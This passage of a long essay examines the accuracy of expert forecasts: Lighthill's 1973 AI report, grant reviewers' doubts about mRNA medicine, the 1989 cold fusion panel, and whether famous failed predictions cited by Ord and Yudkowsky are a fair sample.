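Lighthill's most important and clearest forecast was that no general learning system would exist by 2000, and none did. He attributed the forecast to people who had studied the work, but plainly agreed with them. Language models now learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions on most subjects, although people dispute how general their abilities are. They arrived about twenty years after his deadline, so they do not contradict his forecast. His correspondents' forecasts were much less accurate. Some "able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Michie was more careful, but he too thought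 that complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", were not far off.

Lighthill expected AI to split up, which he called fission, as each part drifted towards the subject it was applied to. By 2000 this had partly happened. Researchers in speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences and methods, and many avoided the term AI, but university AI departments and general AI conferences survived. Since 2012 the parts have moved back together, because neural networks of broadly similar design are now the main method in language, speech and vision.

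**Progress in A and C.** Lighthill named factory assembly as one of the most promising areas, and robots were common in car plants by 2000. He was also right that the 1970s were "not the right decade" to start work on computer tutors that could converse with pupils. That forecast was more useful to a funder than a claim that such tutors would never exist.

### Did the report make itself come true?

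British researchers blamed Lighthill for what some called an "AI winter". Lam answered that nobody can test whether AI would have thrived without the report. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought critics gave too little weight to how small the field was, since her university had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. Lam replied that biology attracted more people because it had produced more results.

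The United States offers a rough comparison because its researchers had far more money, though their robotics projects were also cut in the 1970s. According to Sparck Jones and Lam, market researchers in the mid-1980s predicted annual AI sales of $4 billion by 1990, but by then the estimates were only in the hundreds of millions. Nobody in America or Japan had built a general learning system by 2000 either. More British funding might have brought better speech or handwriting recognition sooner, but it seems very unlikely to have proved the main forecast wrong.

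Lighthill was least successful in judging where progress would come from. He expected it from specialists who knew their own subject well, and they did produce much of it for the rest of the century. The general systems came later, from multilayer neural networks, which began as models of the brain and were eventually used to translate text and recognise speech. They formed the kind of bridge from category C to category A that he said researchers were failing to build. McCarthy did not foresee this either. He thought that models of nerve cells had little to offer AI and that statistical theories had led people to misunderstand perception. Lighthill did see "a real role" for speculative work on neural networks, but only as a way to study the brain.

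## Messenger RNA medicine and the judgment of grant reviewers

Unlike Lighthill, who published his verdict on AI, most funders judge research in private, one application at a time, so outsiders have to infer what they thought of a field. Medicine based on messenger RNA (mRNA) is the best-known recent case. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent years failing to win grants for it. Two mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 reached the public in December 2020, and in 2023 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman shared a Nobel Prize for work that had made them possible. The grant refusals are at most implied forecasts, so they are harder to check than ALPAC's report. But reviewers also give applications numerical scores, and researchers have compared more than 100,000 of those scores with what the research went on to produce.

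### What messenger RNA does, and why scientists doubted it

A cell stores its genes as DNA. To make a protein, it copies the gene for that protein into messenger RNA (mRNA), a temporary molecule that carries the instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery and soon breaks down. In 1984 researchers introduced a way to make mRNA in a test tube for any chosen protein. In principle, a doctor could then inject mRNA and let the patient's cells make the protein. The protein might be a hormone the patient lacks, or a piece of a virus, so that the immune system could learn to recognise the whole virus.

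Animal tests were encouraging. According to the Nobel Prize's *Scientific background 2023*, researchers showed in 1990 that mouse muscle makes protein from injected mRNA. Soon afterwards another group gave mice mRNA for an influenza protein, and the mice produced T cells that attack infected cells.

Making a medicine for people looked much harder. Enzymes that destroy RNA are almost everywhere, including in blood and on skin. mRNA is also large and, like the surface of a cell, negatively charged, so it rarely gets into cells unaided. Positively charged fats could carry it into cells in a laboratory dish, but they had side effects in animals. mRNA made in a test tube also provoked inflammation, and cells made little protein from it.

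Many researchers preferred DNA to mRNA because it is more stable. That was a reasonable choice, but DNA has to enter the nucleus as well as the cell, and DNA vaccines that worked in small animals disappointed in people. Most companies working on mRNA vaccines moved their money elsewhere in the 1990s because stable mRNA preparations cost too much, according to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*, a review of the field.

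### What is on record about the refusals

Karikó joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, in a post without tenure. By 1995 funders had turned down her applications repeatedly, and her superiors told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut (Fortune, 2023). She took the demotion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was 'not of faculty quality'* (2023), which draws on her memoir, reports that a department chair reproached her every year for bringing in too few "dollars per net square footage" of laboratory space. The official made the remark in the headline after she and Weissman had published their main discovery. Two former colleagues told the newspaper that her account of repeated rejection was accurate. When the newspaper asked whether she should have had tenure, the university praised her work but did not answer. She left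 in 2013 for BioNTech, a German company that later developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer.

Accounts differ on how many of Karikó's grant applications failed. Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó* reports that she wrote "grant after grant" in her early years at the University of Pennsylvania and won none. In AFP's *Katalin Kariko, scientific maverick who paved way for mRNA vaccines* (2023), she recalls telling her mother that she never got federal grants. Weissman said "we didn't get most of them" about the applications he and Karikó wrote, which implies that they got some. All three statements could be true, since Weissman joined her later and could apply in his own name.

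The reviewers' reasons are even less certain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, keeps its reviews of unfunded applications confidential, so the public versions come from the applicants. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* quotes Karikó as saying that the work was "too novel", and Weissman as saying that reviewers thought mRNA "will not be a good therapeutic, so don't bother". If reviewers wrote that, they explicitly forecast that the work would have no use. But Weissman was summarizing many reviews from memory, after the vaccines had proved him right.

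Weissman gave a similar account of his colleagues in *Interview with Drew Weissman, 2023 Nobel Laureate in Physiology or Medicine* (Lederman and Greenspan, 2024). He said that well-known scientists at HIV meetings in the early 2000s told him RNA was "never going to go anywhere". These recollections call for some caution, because he also said that mRNA cancer vaccines had already failed in clinical trials when he met Karikó in the late 1990s. *RNA therapy*, a review, dates the first mRNA cancer vaccine to 1995, in mice, and describes a long wait before trials in people. He may have been thinking of later trials.

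### Modified nucleosides and lipid particles

Weissman worked with dendritic cells, which detect invaders and alert the rest of the immune system. He and Karikó found that mRNA made in a test tube activated these cells. At first they saw this as an advantage, since a vaccine has to alert the immune system. But mRNA from mammalian cells did not have this effect, and the two wanted to know why.

RNA is a chain built from four kinds of nucleoside, abbreviated A, U, G and C. Mammalian cells chemically alter some of these after making the chain, but ordinary mRNA made in a test tube has no alterations. When the researchers gave dendritic cells artificial chains that each contained only one kind of nucleoside, only the chain of U's provoked a response. In 2005 they reported that mRNA made with an altered U, such as pseudouridine, did not activate the cells. In 2008 and 2010 they showed that cells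 also made much more protein from altered mRNA, partly because it was less likely to switch on an enzyme that holds back protein production.

The remaining problem was delivering the mRNA. Pieter Cullis and his team at the University of British Columbia had developed fats whose charge depends on acidity. In an acidic solution, the fats are positively charged and bind to mRNA, forming tiny particles around it. In the body, where the solution is less acidic, they lose the charge and become less toxic. Companies then screened large numbers of such fats for better ones. These particles gave mRNA medicine a delivery method it had lacked, and Weissman told Lederman and Greenspan that Cullis should have shared the prize. The Covid-19 vaccines also relied on a way to stabilise the coronavirus's spike protein, and on enormous spending by governments and companies.

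Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna used modified mRNA in their vaccines. Both reported about 95% protection, according to the Nobel Assembly (2023), and regulators cleared them in December 2020. The German company CureVac used unmodified mRNA, and its vaccine was less than 50% effective in its main trial. CureVac blamed new variants of the virus. Weissman blames the low antibody levels that the vaccine produced. His explanation favours his own discovery, but CureVac's volunteers did have far fewer antibodies than people given the other two vaccines.

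### What a refusal implies

NIH panels judged applications on significance, approach, innovation, the investigator's skill and the research environment. A scientist with no tenure, few grants and a borrowed laboratory could lose points for skill and environment even if every reviewer thought that mRNA would work. Each refusal also weakened her next application, so ten refusals were not ten separate judgments of mRNA. Even independent refusals would prove little, because if every application has a one-in-four chance of being funded, about 6% of applicants will fail ten times in a row.

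Reviewers may also doubt that a project is needed without predicting that it will fail. Early in the pandemic, Weissman's group asked the NIH to fund a vaccine against coronaviruses in general. Weissman says the reviewer replied that it was not needed.

American funders had not abandoned the field either. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced government grants for four innovations behind the vaccines: the lipid particles, the making and modification of mRNA, the stabilised spike protein, and mRNA vaccine technology. They found at least $337 million from the three decades before the pandemic, according to Endpoints News' *US spent nearly $32B in public funds on mRNA vaccine development*. Because that sum includes the particles and the spike protein, it does not show how much confidence funders had in mRNA itself. A proven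 use does not guarantee support, either. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, describe increased scrutiny of this research funding years after the vaccines had worked.

A reviewer who thought in 1995 that mRNA would not yield a medicine within a five-year grant was right, and would also have been right to say twenty years. The people at HIV meetings who told Weissman it never would were proved wrong within two decades. The university's decision about Karikó was hardly a forecast, because its stated complaint was that she brought in too little money.

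### How well scores predict results

NIH panels give each application a percentile, where lower is better, and the NIH funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists compared the percentiles of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier publications and grants, training and institution. This let them test whether reviewers' percentiles helped predict a grant's results beyond what the applicant's CV could predict.

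Grants that reviewers rated about ten percentile points worse had 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved in the study, concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue", according to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, percentiles explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better percentile about 54% of the time, compared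 with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

These results are compatible. Fang and colleagues found that each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so two groups of grants ten points apart differ by about 96 citations per grant. That is a large difference, since the median grant in the full sample drew only 116. But a few grants drew thousands, and the standard deviation was 574, about six times the difference between the groups. A funder who chooses thousands of grants by percentile will therefore get noticeably more citations in total, but percentiles are very little help in choosing between two good applications.

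Exceptional work is even harder to pick out because it is rare. The economists counted papers that drew more citations than 99.9% of papers from the same year. The average grant produced about 0.05 such papers. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about 0.05 more than grants near the tenth percentile, which is a large relative advantage, but the difference between the twentieth and thirtieth percentiles was only 0.0004. Even if the best-scored grants averaged 0.1 such papers each, at least nine in ten would produce none.

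Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery. Their figures support this for applications near the cut-off, but less so for the very best, since grants with percentiles of 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest. The economists also found the strongest link between percentiles and results among the best-rated applications. They found no evidence that reviewers were better than the applicants' records at screening out little-cited work.

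Neither analysis includes rejected applications such as Karikó's. The economists doubted that the NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because funded grants with better scores had better results. But they also found that about 1% of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and that these grants, which NIH staff had funded as exceptions, did better than their scores predicted. They are not typical of rejected applications, because staff had picked them out, but they show that panels sometimes gave poor scores to good work that another expert could recognise.

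### How far reviewers agree

An application's score also depends on who reviews it. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a study that recreated the NIH review process, with 43 scientists assessing 25 real applications. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different ones. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were trying to tell good proposals apart, which is harder than rejecting bad ones.

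Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or circumstances. Reliability averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Differences in how harsh reviewers were explained only 3.1% of their disagreement. Most of the disagreement varied from one application to another or had no identifiable source, so removing the harshest reviewers would barely reduce it. Reviewers who saw a wider range of applications agreed more. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had expected.

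More reviewers would help, but a funder would need a lot of them. At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.26. If *r* is that figure, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three reviewers would reach about 0.51, and it would take nine to pass 0.75.

Reviewers seem to agree least about the strongest applications, where funders most need agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of that gap. If two reviewers each picked a fifth of the applications at random, the second would, on average, reject 80% of those the first rejected but pick only 20% of those the first picked.

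Disagreement among reviewers particularly hurts unusual proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funders typically average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. Suppose three reviewers give a conventional proposal 5, 5 and 5 out of 7, and an unusual one 7, 6 and 1. The conventional proposal wins by 5 to 4.7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the other. An idea that one of Karikó's own supporters later called "completely heretical at the time" could easily have lost this way, but nobody can tell whether it did without the scores.

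### Rejected papers that succeeded

Studies of grant review cannot track research that was never done because it was not funded. Journals offer a better test, because authors usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere. In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. On average the editors and reviewers judged well, and papers with worse reviews later received fewer citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, 12 of them without sending them out for review.

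Such journals accept fewer than a tenth of submissions, and editors who picked 7% of the papers at random would have missed all 14 about 36% of the time. The result therefore does not show that editors are biased against outstanding work, but it also gives no sign that they can recognise it.

Smaller studies also find that rejection is right on average. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers rejected by the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation and later published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for the papers it published. The standard deviation for the rejected papers was 28.5, about twice their average, so a few of them were cited far more than the rest.

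Karikó and Weissman's 2005 manuscript was another rejected paper that succeeded. Nature and Science both turned it down (Bansal 2023, *From rejection to the Nobel Prize*), and the journal Immunity published it.

### Citations and practical use

For a long time other researchers cited that paper only a few times a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The economists counted citations up to 2013, seven years before the vaccines arrived. By that measure, a reviewer who had given the work a poor score would have appeared to have judged it well.

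Nearly all the evidence on reviewers tests whether they can predict which work other scientists will cite, and scientists may cite a paper heavily without anyone outside research ever using it. Patents are closer to practical use, though many never lead to a product. The economists counted both patents that acknowledge a grant and patents that cite its publications. Reviewers predicted patents about as well as they predicted citations. That is some evidence that they can judge practical promise on average, but it comes only from applications they had already recommended.

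## Cold fusion, a dismissal that has held so far

Physicists who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 disputed that it happened at all, whereas nobody disputed that messenger RNA carries the instructions for making proteins, whatever grant reviewers thought of it as a medicine. On 23 March that year, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a jar at room temperature. Within eight months, a panel advising the US Department of Energy had rejected their evidence. Nobody has since obtained useful energy from the effect or convinced most physicists that it exists.

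### How Fleischmann and Pons measured the heat

Fleischmann and Pons's cell was a jar of heavy water with a palladium and a platinum electrode connected to a power supply. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. The current splits the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and the palladium absorbs large amounts of the deuterium. Fleischmann and Pons measured more heat than they believed chemistry could explain, so they thought some of the deuterium nuclei inside the palladium were fusing.

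The cells were open, so the gases bubbled out and took with them some of the energy that had gone into splitting the water. The Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), in *Cold Fusion Research*, explained how experimenters allowed for this. If the current is *I* amperes, the gases carry off 1.527 × *I* watts, so at a voltage of *V*,

excess heat = measured heat − (*V* − 1.527) × *I*.

A cell that runs at 5 volts and 0.2 amperes consumes 1 watt. The gases it produces carry away 0.31 watts, so 0.69 watts should appear as heat. If the experimenter measures 0.79 watts, the excess is 0.10 watts. But if a third of the gas turns back into heavy water before it escapes, it releases 0.10 watts inside the cell, which accounts for the whole excess without any fusion.

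The panel found that most of the claimed excesses were well below 1.527 × *I*, so this assumption about the gases mattered a great deal. Closed cells avoid the problem by recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used them properly found no excess heat. Of the groups that had written up their results, five reported excess heat and thirteen did not. When panel members visited laboratories, they never saw a cell that its operators claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

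### The missing neutrons

Physicists had studied the fusion of deuterium for more than 40 years and knew of three outcomes:

| Products | Energy released | Share of reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 MeV | About half |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 MeV | About half |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 MeV | About one in ten million |

One watt is about 6.2 × 10¹² MeV per second, so at an average of 3.65 MeV per reaction, a watt of fusion requires about 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second. About half of these release a neutron. A cell that gave off neutrons at that rate would kill anybody who worked beside it for a few hours. Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have detected about a billionth of the neutrons that the heat they reported would require, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that even this signal was an artefact of their equipment.

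Supporters suggested that fusion inside palladium might favour one of the other outcomes. If it produced only tritium, the fast tritium nuclei would strike deuterium in the metal and release at least ten million neutrons a second per watt. If it produced only helium-4, the rarest outcome would have to become more than 10¹³ times as common, and the energy would have to pass into the metal as heat without any gamma rays. The panel knew of no way for either to happen. No one had found helium in the electrodes, except in early reports that their authors retracted.

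Fusion at room temperature was also hard to explain. Nuclei repel each other and must come extremely close to fuse. Palladium holds a lot of deuterium but keeps the nuclei at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice their distance in a molecule of deuterium gas. Even in the gas, theory predicts only about one fusion a year in a mass equal to the sun's. To match the Utah claims, the rate would have to be 40 to 50 orders of magnitude higher.

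### What the panel concluded

The panel wrote that the heat experiments "do not present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy will result" from cold fusion. It was also not convinced that the heat came from a nuclear process, and said that such fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century. It recommended against special funding and against any research centre for cold fusion, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1990) accepted its advice. The University of Utah's president had suggested that Congress contribute $25 to $40 million towards a $100 million institute, according to Physics Today. The state of Utah had already founded an institute in August 1989, before the panel finished its work, but the institute closed in 1991.

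The panel hedged its verdict. It was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful, cooperative experiments within existing budgets. It said that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved, because supporters could attribute any negative result to an unknown missing condition. It also admitted that calibration errors alone could not explain some sporadic bursts of heat. In one case, a cell reportedly gave off 35 watts for 90 minutes, but the experimenters found no extra tritium afterwards.

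Strictly speaking, the panel described the evidence available in 1989 and made no forecast. It gave no probability or time frame. Officials could still reasonably infer that cold fusion was unlikely to become a source of energy, and that inference remains correct almost 37 years later.

### Later attempts to settle the question

In 2004 the department asked for another review, and the reviewers met the field's supporters, according to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). The 18 reviewers split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real, but about two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive. The department's overall conclusion was much the same as in 1989. Nearly all the reviewers thought funding agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals.

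Google then paid for new experiments. In 2015 Matthew Trevithick, who worked there, approached the chemist Curtis Berlinguette and put together a team of about 30 researchers with $10 million, according to Physics World. The team tried three approaches:

- They packed palladium with as much deuterium as they could, because some earlier experimenters had seen excess heat only at very high concentrations. They could not make stable samples at those concentrations.
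- They heated metal powders in hydrogen and found no unexplained heat in 420 tests.
- They bombarded palladium with pulses of deuterium ions to check an old claim that this produced tritium, and found none.

*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported that the work had "yet to yield any evidence of such an effect", but did not rule the effect out. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, that scepticism was justified but somebody still had to investigate the relevant conditions. That is fair, because the first approach never reached the concentrations it was meant to test.

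In 2023, ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, announced about $10 million for eight projects on low-energy nuclear reactions. Its director, Evelyn Wang, wanted them to find out whether the field showed promise or "conclusively show that it does not", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement. ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) include a University of Michigan test of excess-heat claims with a calorimeter that can measure microwatts, and an MIT search for neutrons and unnatural mixtures of isotopes. ARPA-E does not seem to have published an overall conclusion.

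### Fusion with an ion beam, 2025

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published a paper in Nature that did report fusion in palladium. Their benchtop machine fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell pushes more deuterium in from the other side. According to UBC Chemistry, one volt in the cell loaded as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure would. The extra deuterium gave the beam more to hit, which raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%.

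This result does not support the 1989 claim, because the beam caused the fusion and electrochemistry only supplied extra fuel. Physicists have fused deuterium with beams since 1934, when Rutherford was one of the first to do it. Fleischmann and Pons had no beam, and claimed that electrochemistry alone produced watts of heat with hardly any neutrons. The Canadian group used neutrons as its evidence of fusion, and its machine produced about a billionth of a watt from an input of 15 watts, according to Nature Asia. Most of the beam's energy is wasted, as in the proton experiments that Rutherford had in mind in 1933. When the science writer Philip Ball called the team "vindicated" in The New World, he was referring to its more modest premise that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying.

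One of the ARPA-E projects has produced a more surprising result. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025) fired much slower deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils. The fusion rate should have plunged below a collision energy of 2.5 thousand electron volts (keV), but it levelled off. At 0.25 keV it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate that theory predicts for bare nuclei. The 1989 panel saw no support for the idea that these metals make fusion more likely. If other laboratories confirm the result, the panel will have underestimated the metals' effect.

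Multiplying an almost vanishing rate by 10¹⁸ still gives a very low one, which Karahadian and colleagues put many orders of magnitude below what energy production would need. Their slowest collisions also had about 10,000 times the typical thermal energy of a particle at room temperature. In the arrangement closest to the Utah experiment, with the electrochemical cell running without the beam, the proton signal fell to background levels.

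### The defenders' case

In *Gatekeeping* (2026), Messinger, Metzler and Price argue that physicists rejected cold fusion too quickly, and acknowledge that some of the three work in the field. On 1 May 1989, less than six weeks after the press conference, scientists from the California Institute of Technology attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Their colleague David Goodstein thought the attack ended cold fusion as mainstream science. Steven Koonin, one of the speakers, went on to serve on the Energy Department's panel.

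The defenders' strongest scientific argument is that the failed replications may have lacked a necessary condition. By 1993 American and Japanese groups were reporting that excess heat never appeared below a ratio of 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, which is very hard to reach, and almost always appeared above it. Journals by then almost never published cold fusion papers. Goodstein wrote that the field therefore lost the outside criticism it needed, while its members avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their opponents.

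Supporters can also point to positive reports. Four scientists who reviewed the Utah experiments found evidence of excess heat but no proof of fusion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025) lists several experiments in which researchers reported energetic particles from metals containing deuterium.

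A threshold of 0.85 could explain why many laboratories found no heat, but not why those that did find heat detected so few neutrons. If heat almost always appeared above the threshold, more than thirty years should also have been enough for someone to build a cell that independent laboratories could check. Berlinguette told Discover that heavily loaded palladium is too unstable for reliable measurements. That may explain the slow progress, but it also casts doubt on the earlier measurements. The particle reports are also hard to reconcile. They include charged particles of about 28, 5 and 0.138 MeV, whereas ordinary deuterium fusion produces 3.02 MeV protons. The experiments used different metals and beams, which could explain some of the variation, but no single known reaction would account for all of these particles.

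Messinger and colleagues also argue that critics should have demanded less evidence because wrongly rejecting a cheap, clean source of energy would be an enormous loss. The strength of this argument depends on how likely cold fusion is to work. If it would be worth a trillion dollars, a one-in-10,000 chance is worth $100 million, the price of Utah's proposed institute, while a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $1,000. Nobody can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, so the argument justifies cheap tests much better than it justifies an institute. The panel had recognised the stakes, writing that even one short, valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. It also estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on experiments. Its advice to fund modest further work seems about right.

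### Spin-offs

The search for cold fusion has taught researchers more about metals that hold large amounts of hydrogen, and the Google-funded team had published nine peer-reviewed papers by May 2019. So far, researchers have used that knowledge mainly for other research. The closest thing to a practical spin-off is a radiation source that Berkeley Lab (2026) is advertising. Alpha particles from a radioactive material trigger fusion in a metal loaded with deuterium, which then emits neutrons and protons. The operator can turn the source on or off by changing the amount of deuterium. If anyone adopts it, a forecast that this research would yield nothing will have been wrong, but that would not disprove the panel's doubts about energy.

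### Doubting an effect and doubting its use

Rutherford knew that splitting a lithium nucleus releases energy, and Hardy did not doubt the theorems of number theory. They accepted the science and doubted that anyone would put it to use, at least for a long time. The critics of cold fusion rejected the science itself. Leaving spin-offs aside, the chance that a claimed effect will prove useful is

*P*(use) = *P*(the effect is real) × *P*(use, if it is real).

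Rutherford and Hardy were certain that the results in their fields were real and doubted only that they would be useful. The cold fusion critics thought the effect was almost certainly not real. Many would have thought it quite likely to be useful if it were, since a jar that produced more energy than it consumed would have obvious uses.

Experimenters can test now whether deuterium fuses in a jar by looking for neutrons, but whether a real effect will prove useful may depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet, as atomic power depended on fission. No later discovery can make an effect useful if it doesn't exist. This is a reason to expect forecasts based on doubts that an effect exists to hold up better than forecasts based on doubts about its use. However, cold fusion is only one case, and scientists have also denied effects that turned out to be real, such as continental drift.

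The panel's report contains an example of the other kind of doubt. In muon-catalysed fusion, a muon, which is 207 times as heavy as an electron, binds two deuterium nuclei so closely that they fuse without high temperatures. Physicists sometimes call this cold fusion too, and the panel accepted it as well established. But it expected no net energy from the process, because making muons takes a lot of energy and each muon sticks to a helium nucleus after too few reactions. That forecast could fail if somebody found a way to make muons with much less energy.

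## Whether the famous failures are a fair sample

People who warn against expert pessimism mention Rutherford, but rarely the panel that rejected cold fusion, which has been right for almost 37 years. The philosopher Toby Ord cites Rutherford in *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky also cites him in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on why nobody will get a clear warning before machines match human intelligence. Both treat a few famous errors as evidence about experts in general, which is sound only if those errors are typical.

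### What Ord and Yudkowsky claim

Ord makes a modest claim in a passage that Michael Aird quotes in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. He says that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it but not "to bet our lives against it", because their record isn't good enough. His examples are Rutherford calling atomic energy "moonshine", Fermi calling a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and predictions about the aeroplane. He writes that a "staggering list" of eminent scientists thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away, and that Wilbur Wright put it at least fifty years off, two years before he flew.

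Yudkowsky goes further and thinks it is "very often the case" that a key technology still seems decades away five years before it appears, even to the scientists closest to it. He admits that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was, and "happened to be right". But he argues that the people who were right and the people who were wrong both predicted a long wait because they could not see how to build the technology. If he is right, a listener can learn nothing about the date from such a forecast, even one that comes true.

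These claims need different evidence. Ord only has to show that confident dismissals sometimes fail, since a 1% failure rate is reason enough not to stake everyone's life on such a dismissal. Yudkowsky's "very often" is a claim about frequency, so he would need to know what experts usually say when a technology is close. To show that the forecasts tell us nothing, he would also need to know what experts say when a technology is far off.

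### Aird's reply

Aird strongly agreed with Ord's conclusion but thought the evidence was weak. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* he counted only four cases, which Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on: Rutherford, Fermi, nuclear engineering in general, and flight. He questioned what provoked Szilard in the Rutherford case and what Fermi meant by "remote".

The Wright story comes from a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Aird suggests that Wright may have made this up to improve the story, misremembered it, or said it in a moment of frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, during years of work on flying, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts make in public. Yudkowsky also links to a list of statements by scientists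 who dismissed flight, but the list gives no sources. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on it and found support only for the first.

On nuclear engineering, Yudkowsky points out that most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird answers that governments had kept the work secret. Outsiders who had never heard of the project could be surprised without having made a bad forecast.

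Aird mainly objects to how writers collected the cases. Those who wanted examples of failure either looked for them or already knew some. He also wonders whether three writers used the same four murky cases because clear ones are hard to find, though he admits that he had not searched and that they may have read one another. The simpler explanation seems sufficient, because the aeroplane and the atomic bomb are the first inventions most people would think of.

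Some commenters on Aird's essay defended the examples. One argued that a small sample can be very informative, since someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal by weighing one. Aird agreed, but these cases were not picked at random, as a jelly baby from a packet would be. Another commenter complained that a critic can always find some reason not to count a failed prediction, and doubted that these four were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. That warning is fair, and anyone who excludes Wright's remark because it was private must also exclude private remarks that proved correct.

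Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped the research group AI Impacts collect cases of sudden technological progress, pointed out that even hand-picked examples are useful if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only a hundred important technologies, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, then at least 2% of them took almost the whole world by surprise.

### How little a list of failures can show

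Suppose that experts have made 10,000 forecasts that some field would have no use. If 99% of them were right, there would be 100 failures, and if only 1% were right, there would be 9,900. A writer who wants four good examples could find them in either case, so finding them is hardly evidence for one failure rate over the other. Aird makes this point in a footnote, using the same two percentages.

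Four failed forecasts collected by a writer who searched for failures don't help us tell whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. If the four had been drawn at random, their failure would be strong evidence for the lower figure. The chance of all four failing is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if experts are right 99% of the time, and 0.99⁴, or 96%, if they are right 1% of the time. The result is therefore almost 100 million times more likely under the lower figure.

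A list of genuine failures sets a minimum failure rate. If the list has *L* entries and experts made *N* forecasts, the rate is at least *L*/*N*. For example, four failures in 10,000 forecasts would give a minimum of 0.04%. But nobody knows *N*, because nobody counts these forecasts, and a longer list may only mean that somebody searched for longer. A low minimum may be enough for Ord's purpose, but it can't support the claim that such forecasts fail "very often".

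The same selection affects Hardy and the two AI verdicts. People still discuss them partly because of what happened later. If a committee had dismissed a field in 1966 and the field had then disappeared, few people would read the committee's report today.

### Counting inventions and counting forecasts

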